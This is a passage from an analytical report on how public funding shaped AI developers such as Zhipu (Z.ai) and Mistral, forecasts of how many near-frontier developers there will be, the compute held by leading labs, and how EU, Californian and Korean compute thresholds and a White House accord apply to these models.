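| Period | Raised, yuan | From funds controlled by local governments |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to August 2024 | 2.6 billion | About 0.1 billion |
| November 2024 | 1.4 billion | 0.2 billion |
| December 2024 to May 2025 | 4.4 billion | 2.45 billion, plus 0.95 billion from a fund two-thirds owned by a Tianjin district |

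Local governments supplied about 33 percent of Zhipu's funding, or 44 percent counting the Tianjin fund. Nearly all of the local government money arrived after Zhipu had released four generations of models. Private investors, including Meituan, Ant Group and Tencent, provided most of the earlier funding. The later public investors included funds from Beijing, Zhuhai, Chengdu, Hangzhou and Shanghai. TechNode (2025) reported that two Shanghai state investors had announced a 1 billion yuan investment. Their fund had put in half of that by May 2025.

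State shareholders may have helped more by bringing in customers. The Edge Singapore reports that support from large technology companies and local government funds helped Zhipu win contracts from state-owned enterprises, which prefer custom AI systems on their own machines. Zhipu's revenue was still only 312 million yuan in 2024. Caixin (2025) reports that it lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, mostly because of the cost of developing models and the computing this requires.

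Stock markets then became the main source of capital. In January 2026 Zhipu became the first developer of large models to list its shares, raising about HK$4.35 billion, according to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised it. At the rate of its 2025 losses, that money would last about a year. The company's value rose from about HK$52 billion at the listing to more than HK$1 trillion in June, as Feng (2026) reported in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*. In early October the shares reached HK$720, according to 香港商報's *智譜GLM-5.3登陸AWS 股價曾升逾8%高見720元* (2026). Unless the number of shares has changed a great deal, the company was then worth roughly HK$320 billion (about $41 billion), less than a third of the June figure but about six times its value at the listing.

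The local funds that invested last paid about 61 yuan a share, so they have large gains on paper. Chinese law bars pre-listing shareholders from selling for 12 months after a listing, so the funds cannot take profits until January 2027. Beijing's government also has a reason to promote the company, and did so in *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026).

Even a successful stock listing pays for only a little frontier computing. In June Zhipu planned to raise another 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so the Shanghai listing would pay for about three weeks of Anthropic's computing. Revenue from customers does not yet make up the shortfall, as China's six leading AI firms together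 earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

### Mistral

Mistral's three founders left jobs in Paris with American companies to start it in 2023. Arthur Mensch came from Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix from Meta, where they helped build the first Llama. France had paid for part of their education, and Mensch did his doctorate at Inria, the national computing institute. But they learned to train large models on private companies' chips, whereas the three engineers who came from BLOOM had learned on a public supercomputer.

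Mistral received direct public help early on. The state investment bank Bpifrance took part in its first funding round, and Mistral used Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy, for its first model, alongside chips from the American cloud company CoreWeave. Government contracts came later, including the 2025 agreement with France, Germany and SAP. Consensus Drift notes that Morocco has also chosen Mistral to help develop models for Arabic, Darija and Amazigh.

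Mistral's latest round, in September 2026, raised €3 billion and valued the company at more than €21 billion. In *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral calls it the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. Samsung Electronics led the round, and one of the two co-leaders was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up and the Swedish investment firm EQT manages (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). Luxembourg invested for the first time, and Bpifrance invested again.

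Mistral's announcement doesn't break down the €3 billion by investor. Samsung led the round and probably put in the most, and private firms such as BlackRock, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz also took part, so public investors probably contributed well under half. Public money played an even smaller part in earlier rounds. Private investors led the €385 million round in 2023, and the chip-equipment maker ASML led the roughly $2 billion round of September 2025, which valued the company at $14 billion, according to Goldman.

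Government demand for Mistral's products is harder to measure. Mistral sells itself as an alternative to American suppliers, which appeals most to ministries, armies and companies that worry about being cut off. But most of the customers it names are private, such as Airbus and HSBC, and it says it serves more than 125 large companies. Public investment therefore explains only a small part of Mistral's growth up to 2025. Public anxiety about dependence on the United States probably explains more, although much of the resulting demand came from private buyers.

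Mistral's models are smaller than its valuation might suggest. Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active, and the company trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. At the best rate SK Telecom reached, three months on those chips would come to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the same as Apertus. Epoch estimates that Mistral Large 2, which was near the frontier in 2024, used three times as much. A run with a tenth of Grok 4's compute would have taken 21 months on the Large 3 chips. The newest general models that Mistral listed when it announced its 2026 funding round were Medium 3.5 and Small 4. The company says the €3 billion from that round will pay for more computing to train powerful models, but that is only about a month of Anthropic's spending.

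### How the route works, and where it leads abroad

The two companies suggest a common pattern. A public programme gives researchers large computers before many investors are willing to pay for them, and some of those researchers learn to run a big training job. They then move to a company that can pay them well and buy more chips every year, which a grant seldom allows. The public project loses its best people, can no longer claim to be the most advanced, and either turns to other research or closes.

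Wu Dao is a better example than BLOOM of a public programme that led to a strong independent company. In 2021 Zhipu raised 152 million yuan in its first large funding round, less than half of what the city had already put into the academy. Public money mattered while private investors were cautious. In France the public programme supplied some of the staff, but not the founders or much of the capital.

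Public support also does not guarantee that the resulting company will be based in the country that funded the work. Canada's CIFAR, a research organisation that depends heavily on government money, supported Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks from 2004, when few others would. In 2013 Google bought the company that Hinton had formed with two students at the University of Toronto, and one of them, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI in San Francisco. Some of the talent came back, including the Toronto researchers with Google experience who started Cohere. Finland's Silo AI team is still in Helsinki but now works for AMD. Two of BLOOM's contributors helped build Falcon for Abu Dhabi.

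In China, researchers mostly moved between local employers. A large home market with few American competitors gave their companies customers, and Tencent, Alibaba and Meituan had the money to back them. Some researchers also returned from abroad, including Yao Shunyu, a speaker at the January conference, who had worked at OpenAI and is now at Tencent. France had fewer of these advantages, but Google and Meta had already built laboratories in Paris, so Mistral's founders did not have to move to start a company there.

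### Would the companies have appeared anyway?

Zhipu would have existed without Wu Dao, since Tang's group had founded it before the programme began and it already had products. But it might not have become a leading developer of language models. Without the academy's machines and its 100 researchers, Zhipu might have stayed longer in knowledge graphs, or started training large models only after ChatGPT, as many other companies did.

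Even that delay might not have mattered much to China as a whole. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund and Alibaba built Qwen with its own money, so neither depended on a programme like Wu Dao. Both became at least as important as Zhipu to the supply of open-weight models. This is strong evidence that China would have had several good developers without the academy, but weaker evidence about Zhipu itself. It also doesn't account for indirect public support, such as the universities that trained the engineers.

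Mistral would probably exist even without BLOOM, because its founders had the experience and reputation to raise private money within weeks. Public support might have been what kept it independent, since a company with European investors and government customers has less reason to sell itself to an American one. Aleph Alpha had similar political support and still sold, so such support is not enough to keep a company independent.

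Sweden, Singapore and Germany also trained people to build language models, but their programmes produced no company comparable to Zhipu or Mistral. Such programmes seem to help companies grow faster when they already have good founders, investors and buyers nearby. A government that copies the academy without these is more likely to train staff for somebody else's company. China's advantages are particularly hard to copy, since they include a huge domestic market, many thousands of engineers and local governments rich enough to buy shares in start-ups.

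### What a survey without China misses

CNAS's index of sovereign AI projects excludes China, so it does not show how public support helped produce Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Adding China would not be enough, because the index counts projects, and much of Zhipu's public support came as investment in the company's shares. A reader of the index could easily conclude that public programmes produce small models that fall further behind each year.

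The index also omits Chinese programmes that have had less attention. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a May 2021 plan by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' automation institute, Huawei and a Wuhan development zone to build a platform for general AI and spread it through local industry. In November 2022 Peking University set up another institute in the same zone to build a large-scale simulator of society. The zone was therefore backing general AI research a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, though neither project is a national language model project of the kind this report follows.

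Counting more Chinese projects might not make the outcomes look much better. Many Chinese cities and institutes have backed models, but foreigners mostly hear about the ones that succeeded. Wu Dao, the only Chinese project among the twelve followed here, was included partly because it became famous. A fair estimate of how often public money leads to a company like Z.ai would have to include the Chinese projects that failed.

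## What the outcomes imply for forecasts of the number of developers

Zhipu and Mistral are the strongest independent developers that public support has helped to produce. Whether others will join them affects any estimate of who will be able to build the most advanced AI. Two research groups published relevant forecasts in spring 2025, but both counted models above certain levels of training compute, so their figures do not directly give a number of developers.

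### Two forecasts from 2025

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects how much compute the world will use to train AI models in each year to 2028, then splits each year's total between models of different sizes. It estimates the number of models in a size band by dividing the band's compute by the compute used to train a typical model in that band. For example, if developers use 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in one year on runs of between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and a typical run in that band takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, there are about seven such runs.

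*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028* gives a median forecast of 81 models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent range of 45 to 148. For 10²⁵ FLOP, the range is 103 to 306. It also forecasts a steady 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run, which is how this report defines near-frontier. This count stays steady because its threshold rises with the largest run, while the number of models above a fixed threshold grows as training runs across the industry get larger.

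Epoch AI worked down from the top. It estimated the largest run in each year by multiplying three quantities:

largest run = money spent on the chips × computing speed per dollar × length of the run

In Epoch's median scenario this product grows 4.6-fold a year. Epoch then looked at how training compute had been distributed across models since 2010, with a few near the top and a long tail far below. It stretched or squeezed that distribution to put a chosen number of models within a factor of ten of the largest. For each year, it drew as many models from the distribution as it expected developers to publish and counted those above each threshold. It included only "notable" models, meaning those that were record-setting, highly cited, widely used or otherwise important. It also counted only new training runs, so a reasoning model built on an existing base did not add to the count.

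Epoch varied three of its inputs to make three scenarios. In the conservative one, companies finish the data centres they were already building in 2025 and then stop building bigger ones. In the aggressive one, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and spend accordingly. The last row of the table is a tenth of the first. It shows the hardware a developer would need to do a near-frontier run in the same time as the leader.

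| By 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training cluster | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models in the year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models within a factor of ten of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| All models so far above 10²⁶ FLOP | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Cost of a cluster a tenth as large | $3 billion | $20 billion | $100 billion |

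The scenarios rest partly on judgement. Epoch first put the cost of the 2030 cluster at about $300 billion in the median case and $2 trillion in the aggressive one, then lowered both figures after working out how much electricity all the projected training would need.

At 10²⁶ FLOP, the two forecasts differ less than they appear to. Epoch's median passes 80 models at the start of 2028 and 235 two years later, so a constant growth rate would give about 140 at the end of 2028, well above Kumar and Manning's 81 but within their range. The forecasts disagree more about the number of models close to the largest in training compute. Working back from 11 in 2030 at Epoch's assumed growth of 11 percent a year gives six or seven models in 2025, less than half of Kumar and Manning's figure.

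### How the forecasts have held up

The best public count is Epoch AI's list of models probably trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, which has 33 entries and stops in mid-2025. About a dozen of those models came out in the first half of that year. If that pace held without growing, the total would pass 103, the lower end of Kumar and Manning's range for 10²⁵ FLOP, around the middle of 2028, so the lower end looks safe. Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens more models were likely to cross the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold within months.

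The number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP seems to have grown more slowly at first than Epoch expected. Epoch's median forecast was about 10 models by the start of 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027. Only two models on the list have estimates that high, xAI's Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶, and Epoch marks the Claude figure as speculative. Grok 4, from July 2025, brings the total to three. The true number was probably higher, since eight models on the list have no estimate and the list ends halfway through the year.

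One reason for the slow start is that OpenAI seems to have reduced its training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and argues that its successor, GPT-5, took less. OpenAI was getting more out of extra training after pretraining, but scaling that up would have taken time it did not want to spend while rivals were releasing models. Epoch expected the next flagship to be larger again.

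At 300 trillion operations a second per chip, the best rate SK Telecom reached, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 43,000 of Nvidia's H100s for three months. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so chips were not the obstacle. By the end of 2026, the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP will probably be between 10 and 30, which are Epoch's conservative and median forecasts for the start of 2027. This is a guess based on how much computing power the leading developers have, because they no longer publish how much they use.

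Epoch's forecast was more accurate for models close to the largest training run. By July 2025, five models released that year had an estimated training compute of at least a tenth of the largest run's: Grok 3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro may also qualify, and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, still in training, would too. This count fits a total of six to ten for the year better than 14 to 16.

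### From models to developers

Neither group forecast the number of developers directly, but Kumar and Manning's method sets a limit on it. If the largest run uses a share s of a year's total training compute, at most 1/s developers can train a run of that size that year. Kumar and Manning let s range from 0.05 to 0.5, so the limit ranges from 20 developers down to 2. In Epoch's median scenario, total training compute is about five times that of the largest run, so s is about 0.2 and the limit is about five.

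The limit is much looser for near-frontier developers, who need only a tenth as much. After the largest run has taken its share, the remaining 1 − s can be cut into pieces of s/10:

largest possible number of near-frontier runs = 1 + 10 × (1 − s) / s

If the largest run uses 50 percent of all training compute, at most 11 runs can be near the top. The limit rises to 41 if the largest run uses 20 percent, and to 191 if it uses 5 percent. Epoch's aggressive scenario, with 56 models near the top, is possible only if the largest run uses no more than about 15 percent.

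These are upper limits, and the actual numbers have been far lower. Training Grok 4 in three months at SK Telecom's best rate would have taken the equivalent of about 214,000 H100s. Epoch estimates that the equivalent of roughly 16 million were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, so Grok 4, the largest known training run, would have used a little over 1 percent of the world's AI computing. Many others could have done the same if they had had the chips and been willing to spend the money.

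Kumar and Manning expected more companies to be willing, and cited Inflection and Mistral. Inflection, a Californian start-up, trained Inflection-2 in 2023 with about half the compute of GPT-4, which made it a near-frontier developer. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff, and paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. The remaining company switched to selling AI software to businesses, and late that year its new chief executive said it had stopped competing to build the next generation of models. All of this happened before the forecast came out. Mistral is still training models, though its training runs have fallen well behind the largest ones.

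There are also far fewer developers than models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models in 2025, of which OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. South Korea's LG and China's DeepSeek released 4 each, and Z.ai released 3. Epoch lists 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which come from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of those models.

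That is nearly three models per developer over a little more than two years, and the companies active in the first half of 2025 were releasing about four a year. Dividing by three to four gives four or five developers for Kumar and Manning's 14 to 16 near-frontier models a year, three or four for Epoch's 2030 median, and 14 to 19 for its aggressive scenario. For the conservative scenario, Epoch itself says only one or two developers would keep up the spending. The conversion is rough because Epoch's list includes a few models that share a base with another entry, and removing them would raise the number of developers slightly.

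The same list shows how quickly the group can shrink. In 2024, when the largest known run was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eleven of the twelve developers, including Z.ai, Mistral and Aramco, released a model that used at least a fifth as much compute. The twelfth, Alibaba, qualified with a model that used about 16 percent as much. Then xAI released Grok 3, which took nine times the compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra and raised the cutoff. In the months that followed, only xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that clearly passed it, though Google and Meta probably did too.

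At least twelve developers were near the frontier in 2024, and about five were in mid-2025. The drop is partly due to when companies chose to reveal their models and to one unusually large training run. But no publicly backed developer is known to have produced a model since then that would put it back near the frontier.

### The twelve projects counted

The table gives the latest status of each project in the cohort. In the last two columns, "near-frontier" is defined relative to the largest known training run at the time.

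| Project | Latest position | Still pretraining from scratch | Ever near-frontier | Near-frontier now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Dao | Continued from scratch, at Z.ai | Yes | Yes, 2022 and 2024 | Probably not |
| BLOOM | Ended | No | Yes, 2022 | No |
| Luminous | Being absorbed by Cohere | Yes, small models | Not known | No |
| GPT-SW3 | Switched to a foreign base model | Only as a partner in OpenEuroLLM | No | No |
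| OpenGPT-X | Continued from scratch, through SOOFI | Yes | No | No |
| Falcon | Continued from scratch | Yes | Yes, 2023 | No |
| Jais | Continued from scratch | Yes | No | No |
| SEA-LION | Switched to a foreign base model | No | No | No |
| TAIDE | Used foreign base models throughout | No | No | No |
| LLM-jp | Continued from scratch | Probably | No | No |
| Poro/Viking | Absorbed by AMD | Only as a partner in OpenEuroLLM | No | No |
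| ALLaM | Absorbed by Humain | Not known | No | No |

Five of the twelve projects kept training models from scratch, two switched to foreign base models, three joined or are joining larger organisations, one ended, and TAIDE never pretrained a model of its own. No project's latest position is that it has stopped training. Aleph Alpha came closest, but it released Kolibri in October 2026.

Several of these entries are judgement calls. Wu Dao's near-frontier record was set by the company that Jie Tang's group built. The company's GLM-130B used about 12 percent as much compute as Google's PaLM in 2022, and Epoch estimates that its GLM-4-Plus used about 70 percent as much as Gemini 1.0 Ultra in 2024. The second estimate is based on test scores, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of seven to change the entry. Aleph Alpha never published enough about Luminous to show how close it came to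 the frontier. SOOFI's entry could change soon, since its grant has run out and its larger model has not been released.

Eleven of the twelve projects pretrained a model from scratch at some point, and about six still do. The projects are three to five years old, so roughly 15 percent of them have stopped pretraining each year. With so few cases, the true survival rate over that period could be anywhere from about a quarter to four-fifths. New projects have more than replaced the ones that stopped, and the number of national projects training from scratch more than doubled between the end of 2024 and June 2026.

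The number of small independent developers is therefore growing, while the number near the frontier is not. Three of the twelve were near the frontier at some point, most recently in 2024. None is there now, though Z.ai, the only unclear case, is somewhat uncertain.

### What none out of 21 can show

The CNAS index offers a larger sample, though without China. It lists 21 national projects that train from scratch, and none of their models is near the frontier. It is tempting to turn this into a forecast for the next project, and there is a standard way to do it. Suppose every project has the same chance p of reaching the frontier, and that one project's result tells us nothing about another's. The chance that all 21 miss is then (1 − p)²¹. The largest p that would still produce such a run of misses at least 5 percent of the time satisfies:

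(1 − p)²¹ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.133

On these assumptions, we can be 95 percent confident that the success rate is no higher than about 13 percent. Even if they hold, that limit is not very low. If governments started another 50 such projects and 13 percent succeeded, six or seven would reach the frontier, which would more than double the number of near-frontier developers that existed in mid-2025.

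The calculation is also misleading because the projects are not independent. They buy the same chips from the same company, copy the same published designs, face the same export rules and measure themselves against the same few leaders. If the frontier had stood still for two years, several might have reached it together. Statisticians adjust for this by using a smaller effective sample. If the correlation between any two outcomes is r, n projects carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. A correlation of 0.1 reduces the 21 projects to 7 and raises the upper bound from 13 to 35 percent. At 0.2 there are effectively four projects, and the bound is 51 percent. Nobody knows the correlation, so the range of plausible upper bounds is wide.

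Most of the 21 were also not trying to reach the frontier. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, sets a target of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the compute behind DeepSeek-V3. It treats a model of that size as enough for a country's public services and deliberately sets the target below the frontier. A project that fully achieved this aim would still count as a miss in the calculation above. Estimating how often governments fail to reach the frontier would require counting only those that tried, and hardly any did before 2026.

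Budgets are the larger problem. All 21 results come from projects that could not have paid for a near-frontier run, so the misses were close to certain from the start. These results are almost no evidence about how a project with fifty times the money would do. South Korea's planned frontier programme, at $3.5 billion before private contributions, and Japan's Noetra are both outside the range of the existing data. For these projects, it makes more sense to compare the budget with the price of a near-frontier run.

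A near-frontier training run in December 2026 would cost something like €300 million to €1 billion. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the cost of frontier training has been rising 3.5-fold a year, so a run equally close to the frontier would cost €1 billion to €3.5 billion by the end of 2027. These figures cover only the final run. Soket in India spent three to six times as much on research and development as on its final run, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final runs took only about a tenth of what it spent on research computing in 2024. At those ratios, Korea's fund, even with matching private money, might pay for one developer's first near-frontier model but would be unlikely to pay for the next.

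The cost of training a model above a fixed compute threshold, by contrast, is falling. At the rate per chip that Soofi S achieved, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost nearly €200 million today. Epoch finds that each dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 percent more computing every year. If rental prices follow this trend, the same run will cost about €60 million at the start of 2030, close to what Singapore set aside for its language models in 2023. National projects have so far added nothing to the counts forecast by Epoch and by Kumar and Manning. By 2030 they could add many models above 10²⁶ FLOP without getting any closer to the leaders. Epoch's total might leave them out, since its method covers only notable models.

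### Who holds the computing power

Until recently it was hard to tell how far ahead the leaders were in hardware, because the companies that own most of the chips rent many of them out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing five American developers use for research, training and serving customers combined. Epoch bases the estimates on financial filings, the companies' statements about their electricity capacity and its own study of large data centres, and expresses them as the equivalent number of H100 chips.

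| Developer | Computing used, December 2025 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100s | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Even the smallest of these has far more computing power than any public programme. India's shared pool of more than 45,000 chips, which serves 20 projects and other users, would be about 7 percent of SpaceXAI's total if all its chips were H100s. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years. One data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch's November update, which makes it more than twice as large as the one Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.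 A three-month training run on all of Colossus 2 could use about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, seven times as much as Grok 4.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), which documents these estimates, says they exclude Chinese companies because Epoch's researchers know the American industry better. Alibaba or ByteDance might therefore have more computing than its absence from the table suggests, although where chips have been delivered puts some limit on how much. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The remaining 18 percent has gone to all other countries, and American cloud companies own part of it. Poleg, a commentator who charts Epoch's database by country, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier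 models. His chart covers only models with a published estimate, but no missing model is likely to be big enough to change this result.

However, the five companies together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s, which is roughly half or less of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total in operation at the end of 2025 at around 16 million, which makes their share 38 percent, or 12 million if new chips take six months to install, which makes it 51 percent. The remaining chips run advertising and recommendation systems, serve cloud customers, and train and run smaller developers' models.

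That may change. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and their computing is growing faster than the industry's. In an illustration by Epoch, the two start with 20 percent and quadruple their computing every year while the world's total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent in five.

By the same arithmetic, the two leaders' computing would grow about 1,000-fold in those five years, while everyone else's would still grow nearly 50-fold because the total grows so fast. A national project that kept its place among the others would train models far beyond anything available today, yet it would be 20 times further behind the leaders. This is why a forecast of hundreds of models above a fixed threshold and a forecast of a handful near the frontier can both be right.

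### Why there may be only a few

The strongest argument for forecasting a small number of developers is that the cost of staying near the frontier more than triples every year. Few organisations can fund that except from revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money from their models, spend it on chips and train better models that earn more. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A ministry with a five-year budget can fund a model near the frontier once, but it would then have to explain to a parliament why the next one needs three times the money.

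Past exits also support forecasts of fewer developers. Aleph Alpha and Inflection had investors, staff and working models, but stopped pretraining when the next model became too expensive or a larger company made a better offer. Public projects stopped more quietly, when a grant ran out or they switched to adapting Llama, and few have resumed pretraining.

This argument has two weak points. It depends on revenue continuing to rise to pay for larger runs, and the $1 trillion that Epoch expects the industry to spend on chips and data centres in 2026 leaves limited room for further tripling. It also generalises from the exits to a whole class of developer, although most of the projects were tiny. Mistral and Z.ai, which had substantial funding, are still in business and training their own models, though they have lost ground in compute.

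### Why there may be many

People who expect many developers can argue that those behind need fewer resources than the leaders, because they can use the leaders' published results without repeating most of the experiments. China's open-weight developers have stayed within months of the leaders on tests while using far less computing power.

Extra compute also seems to matter less the more a developer already has. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, with the compute used to build them, adjusting for date and developer. Among the half of major developers' models that used less compute, the score (on a scale that corrects for the ceiling at 100 percent) rose by 1.10 for each step up in compute. In the upper half it rose by 0.47. This suggests that having a tenth of the frontier's compute now lowers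 a developer's test scores by less than it did when all developers were smaller. Developers still differed after the adjustment for compute, and some relatively small firms, such as China's 01.AI, scored higher than their compute would predict. MMLU-Pro is a narrow measure of ability, though, and it rewards the kind of knowledge that followers copy most easily.

The leaders may also slow down. Once OpenAI and Anthropic have taken most of the available chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world makes new ones. The largest training runs would then grow more slowly, and other developers could start to catch up. How much this would help a public project depends on its budget. If the largest run stopped growing and a public project's run was a hundredth of its size, the project would need almost six years to reach a tenth, assuming constant spending and chips that improve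 by 49 percent a year per dollar. If it also doubled its spending every year, it would need about two years.

Epoch's cost scenarios support a similar conclusion. In the conservative scenario, a cluster a tenth the size of the largest costs $3 billion in 2030, and Korea's or Japan's current programme could buy one outright. In the median scenario it costs $20 billion, which neither programme could afford. Renting chips for a single training run would be cheaper but would leave nothing for experiments or a successor model. Public money is therefore most likely to produce near-frontier developers if the frontier stops advancing, but being near it may then be worth less to a government that wanted to share in rapid progress.

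The argument that there will be many developers is stronger for those good enough to matter than for those whose training compute is near that of the largest run. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 favours about five in this second group, perhaps with one or two Chinese companies whose training compute is not public. For that group to reach ten or more by 2030, either the leading developers would have to slow down or several governments would have to spend at a level that only two have announced so far.

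### What would tell them apart

Several events in the next two years should shift these odds. The most direct evidence would be a count of developers, rather than models, that have trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run of 2026. If compute estimates for this year's models show ten such companies, the view that the field is narrowing is wrong. A count of five or fewer would support that view. Any count will rely heavily on test scores, however, because the leading companies are secretive, and test scores are a poor guide to compute when companies train in different ways.

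The leaders' share of the world's chips is easier to follow. If OpenAI and Anthropic held 20 percent at the end of 2025 and grow as in Epoch's illustration, they will have about 27 percent at the end of 2026 and 35 percent a year later. If their share instead stayed near 20 percent, much of the new computing power would be going to others. Some of it would go to advertising systems and cloud customers, so it would also matter whether any developer outside the five had assembled enough chips for a large training run.

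Korea's frontier programme will be the best test of what public money can do, because it is the first with a budget in the right range and a stated aim of approaching the best open models. If the companies it selects have trained a near-frontier model by the end of 2028, the 21 earlier projects will have fallen short mostly for lack of money. If they spend the $3.5 billion and the private matching funds but their training runs are still only a few percent the size of the largest, lack of money alone will look like a poor explanation, and forecasts that assume new entrants will need to come down. The companies' second model will be more informative than their first, since neither BLOOM's team nor Falcon's came as close to the frontier again.

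## What the outcomes imply for governance built around a few laboratories

About five companies were training near-frontier models in mid-2025. National projects have since added small developers, but none that could join those five. Governments have written most of their rules for advanced AI with the large companies in mind, and they choose which companies to cover by a model's compute, a company's revenue, or an invitation to sign a pledge.

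### Whom the rules catch

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can then try to show that the model is not dangerous. Unless it succeeds, it must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the parameters and report serious incidents. The Act applies to any model that a developer sells or publishes in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The Commission can also classify a model below this threshold as a systemic risk based on other evidence, such as test scores or the number of business users.

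Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, compute used to generate synthetic training text counts towards a model's total. SK Telecom had other models rewrite trillions of tokens for A.X K1, but the total would reach 10²⁵ only if the rewriting took four times as much compute as the pretraining. An organisation that modifies another's model becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. AI Singapore used about 1/360 of the original's compute on the Qwen version of SEA-LION, so Alibaba is still the responsible developer under these rules.

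Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha all signed the code in 2025. The safety chapter has had no practical effect on Aleph Alpha so far, since Kolibri would have needed about 480 trillion tokens of training to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

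California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Any developer above the threshold must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

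| Model | Training FLOP | Over the EU's 10²⁵ | Over California's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v1, 7B | 4 × 10²² | No | No |
| Soofi S | 5 × 10²³ | No | No |
| A.X K1 | 2 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Falcon-180B | 4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Apertus-70B | 7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Aramco's model | About 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Barely | No |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GLM-4-Plus (Z.ai) | About 3.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
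| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Of the twelve projects followed here, only Wu Dao has a known successor above the EU AI Act's compute threshold. That successor is GLM-4-Plus, and its training compute is an estimate from test scores. The threshold has had little practical effect on the three state-linked models above it, because the Act as adopted gives providers of models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

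Aramco, LG and SK Telecom all earn far more than SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million a year, so only the compute test keeps them outside the law's full duties. The revenue test would matter more for a start-up like Zhipu, whose 2024 revenue was less than a tenth of the threshold.

South Korea also set the threshold for the safety duties in its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Even a contest team that spent six months of chip time on a single training run would use less than a tenth of that, so the government's own national models fall well outside those duties.

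### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no threshold. It covers the six companies whose executives signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

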